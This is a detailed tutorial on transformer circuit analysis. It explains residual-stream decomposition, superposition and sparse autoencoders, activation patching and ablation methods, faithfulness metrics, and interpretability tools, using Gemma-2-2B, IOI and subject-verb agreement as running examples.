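# Analysing a transformer circuit from blocks and attention heads down to tokens and sparse features

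## The four levels of detail and what a sparse feature is

Circuit analysis is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. A large language model has billions of weights, but a single behaviour, such as completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris", may depend on a small share of its parts. Those parts and their connections form the circuit for that behaviour. To find the circuit, researchers change or remove parts of the model and measure how much the output changes.

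Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers with the same design. An analyst can treat a whole layer as one unit, examine the units inside it, or ask at which word of the prompt those units matter. The finest level of detail usually consists of sparse features, which a separate network learns from the model's internal activity and which are not parts of the model itself. Sparse features take the most explaining, and much of the disagreement in the field is about them.

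### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The running example is Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind with a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens (Gemma Team, 2024, *Gemma 2*). The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector of 2,304 numbers.

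That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum kept at each token position. Each later part of the model takes the sum so far, computes something from it and adds the result back without overwriting the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture this way.

One layer, or block, does this twice. Its attention part goes first. In Gemma-2-2B it consists of eight attention heads, which share four sets of key and value weights between them, and the job of a head is to carry information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head has two halves. The QK circuit compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1. The OV circuit multiplies each of those source vectors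 by a fixed matrix. The output of the head at position i is then a weighted sum:

output(i) = Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · W_OV, over all positions j up to i

If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on "France", its output is mostly whatever the OV matrix makes of the vector at "France".

Then comes the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, which works on one position at a time and has no access to the others. It multiplies the stream vector by a wide matrix and applies a non-linear function to each resulting number. In Gemma-2-2B this gives 9,216 numbers per block, and each of them is a neuron. A further matrix projects them back to 2,304 dimensions. Every neuron has its own row w in that matrix, so the output of the MLP is

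n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n₉₂₁₆w₉₂₁₆

where n is the activation of each neuron. In other words, a neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is.

After the last block, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix to get the logits. Since every part of the model adds its output to the stream, the vector at that point is the sum of 235 vectors, made up of the token's own embedding, 208 head outputs and 26 MLP outputs. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding, so each of the 235 vectors makes a separate contribution to every logit. An analyst can therefore calculate how much one head in block 14 raised the logit for "Paris".

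Gemma 2 complicates this a little. The model rescales each attention and MLP output before adding it to the stream, and rescales the stream again before the unembedding, by factors that depend on the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to treat these factors as constants. Gemma 2 also caps the final logits with the function 30·tanh(logit/30), so a sum of 20 becomes 17.5. The cap doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, but the shares no longer add up exactly to the final score. A direct share is also only part of a unit's influence. A head in block 3 may contribute nothing directly to "Paris" but still matter a great deal because a head in block 14 uses what it wrote.

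### Circuits, and how many units there are to search

We can capture that indirect influence in a graph where each unit is a node and a line connects it to every later unit that can read what it wrote. Because all units read from and write to the shared stream, a unit in block 3 has a line to every unit in block 25 as well as to those in block 4. A circuit is a small subgraph that accounts for one behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines it in nearly those words and notes that researchers commonly take heads and MLPs as the nodes, though some use neurons or sparse features.

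The choice of node greatly changes the size of the search. The counts below are for Gemma-2-2B, with a 20-token prompt as an example.

| Unit | Number in the model | Number on a 20-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 26 | 520 |
| Heads and MLPs | 234 | 4,680 |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 4,792,320 |
| SAE features (width 16k, one site per block) | 425,984 | 8,519,680 |

The last column is there because a unit can do different things at different positions. Position is therefore more a second axis than a smaller kind of part, and it multiplies the number of units at every other level.

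The Gemma Team's table lists a "feedforward dim" of 18,432, exactly double the neuron count, because the MLP in Gemma has two input matrices, each 9,216 wide. The model passes the result of one through the non-linear function and multiplies it, number by number, by the result of the other. Those 9,216 products are the neurons. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) also lists 9,216 in a table of model settings. The Gemma Team's own parameter count confirms the figure, since three matrices of 2,304 by 9,216 in each block give exactly its total of 2,024,517,888 non-embedding parameters.

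Gemma-2-2B has a fixed number of neurons, but its feature count depends on who trained the sparse autoencoders and how wide they made them. The count used here is 26 blocks times 16,384 features and comes from Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained autoencoders at three sites in every block, and including all three would triple the count to 1,277,952. At a few sites, they trained autoencoders with up to about a million features each.

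Analysts start near the top of the table because testing the smaller units takes much longer. The straightforward way to measure what a unit does is patching, which means running the model with the unit's activation swapped for its value on another prompt and seeing how the answer changes. Each unit needs a separate run. At an assumed ten runs a second, the 234 heads and MLPs take 23 seconds, the neurons take 6.7 hours, and the neurons at each of 20 positions take five and a half days. Pairs also matter, because two units may do the same job, in which case removing either one alone changes nothing. Testing pairs takes even longer, since there are 27,261 pairs of heads and MLPs and almost 29 billion pairs of neurons.

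Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of every unit at once, but someone still has to examine the results. The top tenth of the heads and MLPs is 23 units, which a person can go through in an afternoon, while the top tenth of the neurons is about 24,000.

Stopping at the coarse level has a price, though, and Li and Subramani put figures on it. They extracted circuits for six tasks, from two-digit addition to school science questions, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task they kept the top tenth of the units by estimated effect, and the units that recurred in at least half of the examples became the circuit for the task. With heads and MLPs as units, that shared circuit covered 88.6% of a single example's circuit at the median. With neurons it covered 3.9%. (Both figures come from one of their two scoring methods; the other gives 78.4%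 and 4.5%.)

They then set whole circuits to zero and measured accuracy. Zeroing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing the circuits of other tasks did, or 5.4 points more under the other scoring method. For neuron circuits the gap was 29.4 points. Circuits of heads and MLPs are therefore stable from prompt to prompt but separate tasks poorly, largely because the same MLPs appear in all of them. Finding what is particular to a behaviour requires a finer level of detail.

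### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The neuron is the obvious unit to examine, and there is a decent theoretical reason to expect neurons to mean something. If a layer were purely linear, one could rotate its hidden vector, undo the rotation in the next matrix and get the same output, so no coordinate would be special. The MLP breaks this symmetry by applying its non-linear function to each neuron separately, and Ferrando and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are therefore more likely to be meaningful. No such function acts on the 2,304 coordinates of the residual stream one by one, so there is much less reason to expect any of them to represent anything.

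In practice many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard example, a neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to excite it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so it was not responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Such neurons quickly make a circuit diagram hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, which an analyst cannot separate.

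The leading explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, present it as a hypothesis, which is fair, but a toy case shows that it would work. Take a layer with two neurons and three features, and give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

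d₁ = (1, 0)  d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)  d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

At full strength, feature 1 sets the two neurons to (1, 0), feature 2 sets them to (−0.5, 0.87), and feature 3 sets them to (−0.5, −0.87). Neuron 1 responds to all three features, and a reading of −0.5 on it could mean feature 2 or feature 3. Neuron 2 responds to features 2 and 3. Both neurons are therefore polysemantic, even though each feature has a single meaning. If only one feature is active at a time, the two readings together identify it.

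Features can be confused when more than one is active at once. Features 1 and 2 together give (0.5, 0.87), which is the opposite of d₃. All three together cancel out, giving (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are rare. If each is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, then exactly one feature is active on about 2.9% of tokens and two or more on about 0.03%. The layer can then represent a third feature, with confusion on about 1% of the tokens where any feature is active.

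### What a sparse autoencoder does

If superposition is right, the thing to look for is the set of directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a wide network with a single hidden layer that learns a set of directions by trying to rebuild the model's activations from only a few of them at a time. In the version that Lieberum and colleagues use, it has an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

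Here x is an activation vector from the model and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned biases, and f is the list of feature activations. This list is much longer than x. For an SAE on Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, f has 16,384 entries and x has 2,304. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero and leaves none negative. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1. Lieberum and colleagues call these learned units "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts they may or may not correspond to, though "feature" is the more common word.

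Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term adds a penalty of λ for each active feature. The number of active features, averaged over many tokens, is the L0 that people use to compare SAEs.

In the toy example, let the columns of D be d₁, d₂ and d₃, let E be the transpose of D, and set both biases to zero. Let σ be the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The encoder then takes the dot product of x with each direction. Two directions 120 degrees apart have a dot product of −0.5.

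When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, x is d₁ and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, which gives f = (1, 0, 0). The decoder then returns d₁, so the reconstruction is exact.

With features 1 and 2 both at strength 1, x is d₁ + d₂. Each lowers the other's score by 0.5, so both score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Feature 3 scores −1, which is set to 0. So f = (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns x̂, which is half of x. The SAE has found the right features, but at half their strength. The missing half, x − x̂, is the error term, the part of an activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild.

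Unequal strengths can cause worse errors. If feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.4, the scores are 0.8 and −0.1. Feature 2 drops off the list because its score is negative, so an analyst who looks only at f can't tell that it was present.

No choice of encoder weights would fix this. To recover the strength of feature 1 correctly in every pair, its row in E would need a dot product of 1 with d₁ and of 0 with both d₂ and d₃. But the three directions sum to zero, so the three dot products must also sum to zero, and the required values sum to 1. Real dictionaries have many more dimensions. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/48 in size, so a single pair interferes far less than in the toy example. But learned features are not random directions, and many of them can be active on the same token. Whatever the features miss goes into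 the error term, which has no label.

The form of the penalty matters too. Early SAEs used ReLU and penalised the total size of the activations (an L1 penalty) instead of their number. In the toy with feature 1 alone, that means choosing a strength s to minimise (1 − s)² + λs, and the best s is 1 − λ/2. At λ = 0.2 the SAE outputs 0.9 for a feature whose true strength is 1, and it shrinks every feature in this way. Penalising the number of active features removes this bias, since 0.9 and 1 incur the same penalty. Gemma Scope combines this penalty with JumpReLU, which gives every feature its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. A threshold that is too high can remove real features. In the toy's second example, any threshold above 0.5 would delete both features and leave the whole of x in the error term.

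### The microscope comparison and the tools

People often compare moving from layers down to features with increasing a microscope's magnification. The comparison goes back to *Zoom In* (March 2020), in which Olah and colleagues argued that microscopes had changed what biologists studied as well as how finely they saw it, and that interpretability might be at a similar point. They made three speculative claims about networks: features are the basic units, weights connect them into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models. They set these beside three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, and noted that his third was badly wrong.

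OpenAI's *Microscope*, named after the same idea, is a collection of images for every significant layer and neuron of eight or nine vision models (the announcement gives both numbers). Each neuron has its own link, so a sceptical reader can check a claim such as "this car detector combines that wheel detector with that window detector" in seconds.

The comparison to a sharper lens, which shows the same object in more detail, works well for blocks and heads because a head is part of a block. It fails at the last step, from tokens to sparse features, because an SAE replaces the model's activations with an approximation that leaves some reconstruction error.

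Several interactive tools let an analyst look at one or more of these levels without writing much code. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) introduced BertViz, which draws attention patterns. Transformer Debugger, which OpenAI released in 2024, covers more kinds of unit than most such tools. Neuronpedia is a website for browsing features.

| Tool | Levels it shows |
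|---|---|
| BertViz | Heads, token positions |
| LM Transparency Tool | Blocks, heads, token positions, neurons |
| Transformer Debugger | Heads, neurons, SAE features |
| Neuronpedia | SAE features, and neurons for some models |
| HeadVis | Single attention heads |

BertViz has three views. The model view is a grid of thumbnails with a row for each layer and a column for each head, which is useful for models with many heads, such as BERT-Large with 384. The attention-head view draws lines from each token to the tokens it attends to. Vig used it to find a head in GPT-2 small that appears to link "She" to "nurse" and "He" to "doctor" after the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question." The neuron view shows how a head arrives at its pattern. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the head's query and key vectors, not MLP neurons. In one GPT-2 head whose attention fades with distance, Vig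 traced most of the fading to a few of these coordinates. BertViz cannot show whether a pattern matters for the answer, because a head may attend strongly to a token and then write nothing useful.

Transformer Debugger, a tool in OpenAI's *transformer-debugger* repository (2024), starts from a specific model behaviour. A user might ask why the model outputs token A instead of token B on a given prompt, or why a certain head attends to a certain token. The tool identifies the attention heads, neurons and SAE features that contribute to the behaviour, so the user can examine units from different levels together. It shows an automatically generated explanation of what activates each unit most strongly, and it traces connections between units to help find the circuit. The user can also intervene in the middle of a run and see the effect. The code supports only GPT-2 models and their autoencoders,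 and as of May 2025 its last update was in June 2024.

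## Setting up the question: prompts, score and ablation

Before looking for a circuit, an analyst has to make the behaviour measurable by choosing a set of prompts, a score for the model's answer, and a rule for what to substitute when ablating part of the model. Changing any of these choices can change the circuit the analyst finds.

### Two behaviours and a score

The simpler of the two running examples is subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The parent", the reverse. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) built prompt pairs like this in four sentence patterns, and researchers still use the task. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows the agreement circuit of Pythia-1B, a small open model, through training.

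The other example is indirect object identification, or IOI. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads, using prompts built from 15 templates with random names, places and items. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and the name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

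The usual score for both tasks is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. For "The parents" it is logit(are) − logit(is). Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small across 100,000 IOI prompts. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, since e^3.56 ≈ 35.

Subtracting one answer's logit from the other's removes whatever raises both equally. A head that boosts every name equally helps the model complete the sentence but not choose between Mary and John, so its contribution to the score cancels. Like the logits themselves, the logit difference is nearly additive across the model's units.

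Probability is a worse score than the logit difference because it saturates. If "are" and "is" were the only candidates, a head that adds 2 to the logit difference would raise the probability of "are" from 50% to 88% if the difference was 0, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if it was already 4. Probability also cannot fall below 0, which can hide heads that push against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used altered IOI prompts on which the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. They missed one of the two harmful heads that Wang and colleagues had found when they scored by probability, but found both when they used the logit difference.

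### Choosing the counterfactual prompt

"The parent" is a counterfactual prompt for "The parents", meaning a minimally changed version with a different correct answer. Many papers call the original prompt clean and the changed one corrupted. Comparing the two can reveal only the parts of the model that respond differently to them, not those that respond the same way to what the prompts share, such as the need for a verb.

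A good pair therefore differs in only one respect. "The parents" and "The dog" would be a poor pair because the nouns differ in meaning as well as grammatical number. The prompts should also have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

In IOI it is easy to change two things by accident. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several ways of altering an IOI prompt, and three of them look like this when applied to the example above:

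| Counterfactual prompt | Right answer | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave a drink to | John | The answer, and whether it is the first or second name |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave a drink to | John | The answer only |
| When Alice and Bob …, Carol gave a drink to | None | All the names, and the fact that one is repeated |

Wang and colleagues found that the circuit passes along both the identity of the repeated name and its position, and that position has the larger effect. An analyst who used only the prompt in the top row could therefore easily mistake a head that tracks position for one that stores the name, even though that prompt changes a single word and looks like the cleanest of the three.

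The choice of word also matters. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected just one of the three main name mover heads. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" to random names, they found all three with almost every scoring method they tried.

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words, so they don't have to find suitable replacements. Zhang and Nanda advise against this where a word swap is possible. On ordinary IOI prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise added, they attended almost equally to the two names (0.26 and 0.21), so the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information.

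### Patching in both directions

Patching copies an activation from one run into another. An analyst can run the model on the corrupted prompt and restore one part to its clean value, which researchers call denoising. Or they can run it on the clean prompt and insert one part's corrupted value, which is called noising. For a restored part, the usual score is

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

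where each term is a logit difference. If the model scores 4 on "The parents" and −4 on "The parent" (both measured as "are" minus "is"), and restoring one head brings the corrupted run up to 1, the effect is 5/8, or about 0.63.

A patch that only damages the model can also score well. If it makes the logits for "are" and "is" equal, the logit difference rises from −4 to 0 and the effect is 0.5, although the model has recovered nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately.

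Restoring a part tests whether its clean value is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Inserting a corrupted value tests whether the clean one was necessary. The two tests can disagree completely, as in a small case where a later unit depends on two earlier ones, A and B:

| The later unit needs | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Behaviour lost |
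| Either A or B | Behaviour restored | No effect |

Real models contain both arrangements. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. Corrupting a head that has a backup makes it look less important than it is.

Restoring has a different limitation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", since its clean value already includes the effect of the head's copying. Restoring the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is still corrupted, so an analyst who only restores parts would find the neuron and miss the head.

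### Zero, mean and resample ablation

To test a whole circuit, the analyst ablates everything outside it and must choose the replacement values. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 6 on plural subjects and 4 on singular ones. On a plural prompt, zero ablation sets the activation to 0 and mean ablation sets it to 5. Resample ablation sets it to its value on another prompt, which is 4 if that prompt is the singular counterfactual.

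Only 2 of the neuron's 6 units of activation depend on whether the subject is singular or plural. The other 4 are constant, and later layers may rely on them as a fixed offset. Zero ablation removes all 6, so it may break the model in ways unrelated to agreement. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy and switched to mean ablation. Li and Subramani used zero ablation to compare task circuits, but they point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value.

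Mean ablation has its own problem, because the neuron in the example never takes its mean value of 5. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges this kind of objection but still uses the mean, reporting that it gives much more complete circuits than patching does.

The average also depends on which prompts are used to compute it. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the repetition that the circuit has to detect. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each template, which removed the repetition but kept the grammar.

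### Faithfulness and completeness

Let m be the average logit difference. Write m(M) for the full model, m(∅) for the model with everything ablated, m(C) for the circuit alone, and m(M∖C) for the model without the circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use these definitions:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

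Suppose the full model scores 4.0 on agreement and 0.5 with everything ablated. The circuit alone scores 3.3, and the model without the circuit scores 1.2. Then

faithfulness = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8

completeness = (1.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2

The circuit reproduces 80% of the behaviour (a faithfulness of 0.8), and 20% of the behaviour remains without it (a completeness of 0.2). A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness is better, despite the name.

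The two numbers add up to 1 here, but they don't have to. If a model contains two copies of the same mechanism and either is enough to do the task, one copy alone has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, the worst possible value, because the other copy is still enough when this one is ablated.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports something similar in a real model. Keeping one comparison set of attention heads in Llama-3B and zeroing the others retained 69.9% of the model's accuracy, so those heads would have looked important if judged by faithfulness alone. But zeroing only that set lowered accuracy by only 5.6%.

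Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because some heads push against the right answer and a circuit that leaves them out may score higher than the full model. If a circuit leaves out both helpful and harmful heads, their effects may cancel, and faithfulness can be close to 1 even though the circuit is incomplete.

Published figures don't all use the same formula. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, which is 3.10 divided by 3.56 with no baseline subtracted. In the worked example, that method would give 3.3/4.0, or 0.825. Their completeness test is also stricter. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the two scores. Random sets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps, but a search for the worst case found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

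The score also depends on which parts the experiment ablates. Wang and colleagues left every MLP intact, so their 87% is the score for the circuit's heads together with all the MLPs. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) keeps all attention heads and the early MLP neurons intact when it tests a circuit, but ablates them for the baseline. Some of the measured faithfulness may therefore come from parts outside the circuit, and even an empty circuit could score above zero.

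### The same circuit under different ablations

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, kept the published IOI circuit and varied only the test. Resampling gave lower faithfulness than averaging, and the difference was clear when they ablated whole heads. Ablating at every token position, instead of treating each position separately, also lowered the score. When they ablated individual connections between heads and treated each position separately, which most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described, the median score rose well above 100%.

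The order of averaging and dividing also affected the result. Suppose the full model scores 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit scores 3 and 0.5. Averaging the scores first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 500%)/2, or 288%. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in the IOI data, where a few prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands.

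Miller and colleagues argue that these results differ because each ablation method answers a different question, rather than because of errors in measuring a single true circuit. Their example is a tiny transformer, built from a known program, that outputs the proportion of x's so far. One connection in it carries only position information, which is the same on every prompt. Resampling leaves that information unchanged, so the connection falls outside the circuit. Zero ablation destroys it, so the connection has to be included. Both results are correct. For IOI, zero ablation tests how the model produces Mary's name at all, including the decision to output a name, while mean ablation leaves that decision intact and tests how the model picks Mary.

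The choice of replacement value doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that picks up the rule "add one to every sum" from examples. Ablating the heads responsible returned the model to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to the example. But *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which searches for backup heads in the IOI circuit, shows that a weak method can be quite sensitive to the replacement. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with means, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's own method, which ablates heads together, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under all four replacements tried.

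It is sensible to state the ablation along with the score and, where possible, to try more than one ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), for example, measures the effect of the same set of heads under removal and under patching in both directions.

### Templates that are too narrow

A circuit can do well on every test prompt and still not support the claim made for it. If all the agreement prompts look like "The parents", a circuit that copies the number of the latest noun will pass. The benchmark therefore includes sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where this circuit will fail because the latest noun is plural but the next word should be "does".

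IOI has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions Mary again, so that both names were repeated. The average logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name the higher logit 23% of the time. It is therefore safer to describe the mechanism as finding the name that occurs only once than as finding the indirect object.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using narrow prompt variations while exploring and a wide range of prompts when confirming a circuit. Small differences in results between templates may be due to chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits found on one variant of a task against other variants, but first measures how much faithfulness changes when only the sample of prompts changes. For sequence completion, resampling changed faithfulness by 2.8 to 7.5 percentage points.

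### When there is no counterfactual

Many behaviours have no obvious minimal pair. In a request for a poem, for example, it is hard to say which single word to change. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) calls building such pairs the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. The common fallback is to compare each activation with zero, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, reserves zero ablation for this situation.

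A zero baseline does not cancel what the two prompts have in common. With the counterfactual as the baseline, the neuron with activations of 6 and 4 differs by 2 and a neuron with an activation of 6 on both prompts differs by 0, so only the first can belong to the agreement circuit. With zero as the baseline, both differ by 6. The resulting circuit will tend to include parts that respond to English text, nouns or the start of a sentence, and the analyst has no easy way to separate them from the parts that handle grammatical number.

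Scoring one answer against another recovers some of what is lost without contrasting prompts. Arora and colleagues searched for agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B using only the original prompts and a zero baseline, but still scored "are" against "is". Of the units they compared, MLP neurons gave the smallest circuits, whether the final test used mean or zero ablation. For open questions about state capitals, they also had no fixed wrong answer, so they used the sum of the five highest logits. This sum also gives a higher score to any part of the model that raises all five candidates together, an effect the logit difference was meant to exclude.

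## Finding the blocks and heads that matter

Gemma-2-2B has 26 blocks, few enough to test one at a time, so the search usually begins with them. Analysts can measure what the residual stream holds after a block, what the block adds to the answer, or what the model loses without it. These measurements often disagree because a block can matter in several ways.

### Four measurements of a block

Suppose the original prompt is "The parents of the boy", which should continue with "are", and the counterfactual is "The parent of the boy". To patch the residual stream, an analyst runs the model on the counterfactual and, after a chosen block, overwrites the stream with its value from the original run. The analyst patches one token position at a time, because the later blocks have no other input and overwriting every position would restore the answer completely at any depth.

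Patching the last position, "boy", before the first block has no effect because both prompts have the same token there. Patching it after the last block restores the whole score because the model computes the logits from that vector. Between these points, a rise in the effect helps locate the blocks that matter. For example, a jump from 0.1 after block 13 to 0.8 after block 14 suggests that block 14 brought the subject's grammatical number to the last position.

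The logit lens needs only one prompt. It multiplies the residual stream after any block by the unembedding matrix, as if the model ended there, which ranks the tokens at that depth. This works most simply in GPT-2 and Gemma, which use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. Llama and Mistral use separate matrices. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) notes that the input matrix makes early layers easier to read, so its visualisation tool blends the two. At layer 8 of 32, the blend is three quarters input matrix and one quarter output matrix.

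Brunello and colleagues used the lens to study a mistake by Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was asked to reverse 13843234 and wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. At the first wrong digit, the MLP output in the fourth-last layer decoded to the correct 8, but the stream still decoded to 3. When they inserted the vector for 8 into the stream, the model wrote all eight digits correctly and then added a ninth. This is weak evidence about the cause, since inserting an answer late in the model tends to produce that answer whatever caused the mistake.

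A block's direct contribution to the logits equals the change in the logit lens across the block, as long as the scaling factors stay fixed.

Finally, analysts can skip a block by setting its attention and MLP outputs to zero, so that the residual stream passes through unchanged. They can measure the damage as a drop in the agreement score or a rise in the average prediction loss on ordinary text. A rise in loss shows only that the model needs the block for something, so it is most useful as a control. If skipping a block greatly raises the loss on ordinary text, a drop in the agreement score is weak evidence that the block has a specific role in agreement.

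The invented figures below are for two blocks in a model whose agreement score is 4.0.

| Measurement | Block 14 | Block 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Patching effect at the last position, before and after | 0.1 → 0.8 | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Logit lens, "are" minus "is", before and after | 0.2 → 0.3 | 0.5 → 3.4 |
| Direct contribution | +0.1 | +2.9 |
| Change in score when skipped | −3.4 | −1.2 |

Block 14 moves the subject's number to the last position but has little direct effect on the logits, so an analyst who relied on direct contributions or the logit lens would miss it. Block 20 turns the information into an answer. Patching shows no jump at block 20 because the information has already reached the last position. Skipping block 20 causes a drop of 1.2 rather than 2.9, which a later block would explain if it made up for part of the loss.

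Such compensation occurs in real models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that during factual recall, knocking out one attention layer causes another to increase its effect. Single-layer tests can also miss a function that many layers share. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time, only the first was essential for indirect object identification. But knocking out all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

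### The LM Transparency Tool

These measurements rank blocks but don't show the path from the prompt to the answer. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents a browser-based program that draws such paths for a single prediction, using a method from *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024).

The program treats the model as a graph with two nodes per block at each token position, one for the stream after attention and one for the stream after the MLP. It starts from the top node at the position of the prediction and calculates the importance of each vector summed to form that node. It keeps the connections whose importance is above a threshold, then repeats this from the nodes they lead to, down to the embeddings.

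If y is the sum and z one of the vectors in it, then

proximity(z) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

and the importance of z is its proximity divided by the total for all the vectors in the sum. The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Suppose the stream is (3, 1) and an MLP adds (1, 1), giving (4, 2). The size of the result is 6. The old stream differs from it by 2, so its proximity is 4. The MLP output differs by 4, so its proximity is 2. Their importances are 0.67 and 0.33.

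The formula does not count removing something from the stream as a contribution. If the stream is (2, 4) and an MLP adds (0, −2), the result is (2, 2). The MLP's proximity would be 4 − 6 = −2, which the formula sets to zero, so the graph leaves out the MLP even though it halved the second coordinate.

The user sets the threshold, and a higher one makes the graph sparser. Ferrando and Voita use 4% for their example of "Mary" in GPT-2 small. The threshold applies to one step at a time, so two successive connections of 5% each both stay in the graph, although their product is only 0.25%. Ferrando and Voita usually discard weak contributions from individual heads before adding up the rest, so ten heads that each carry 3% from the same token would all be dropped, although they carry 30% together. MLPs are more likely to stay in the graph because the method doesn't split them up as it splits attention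 into heads.

Clicking on an attention connection opens the block and shows how important each head was. For each head, the tool draws a map of attention weights, as BertViz does, and a second map of the head's contributions. Clicking on an MLP lists the neurons that contributed most at that step, which may not be the most active ones. The user can also see which tokens each head or neuron promotes and suppresses.

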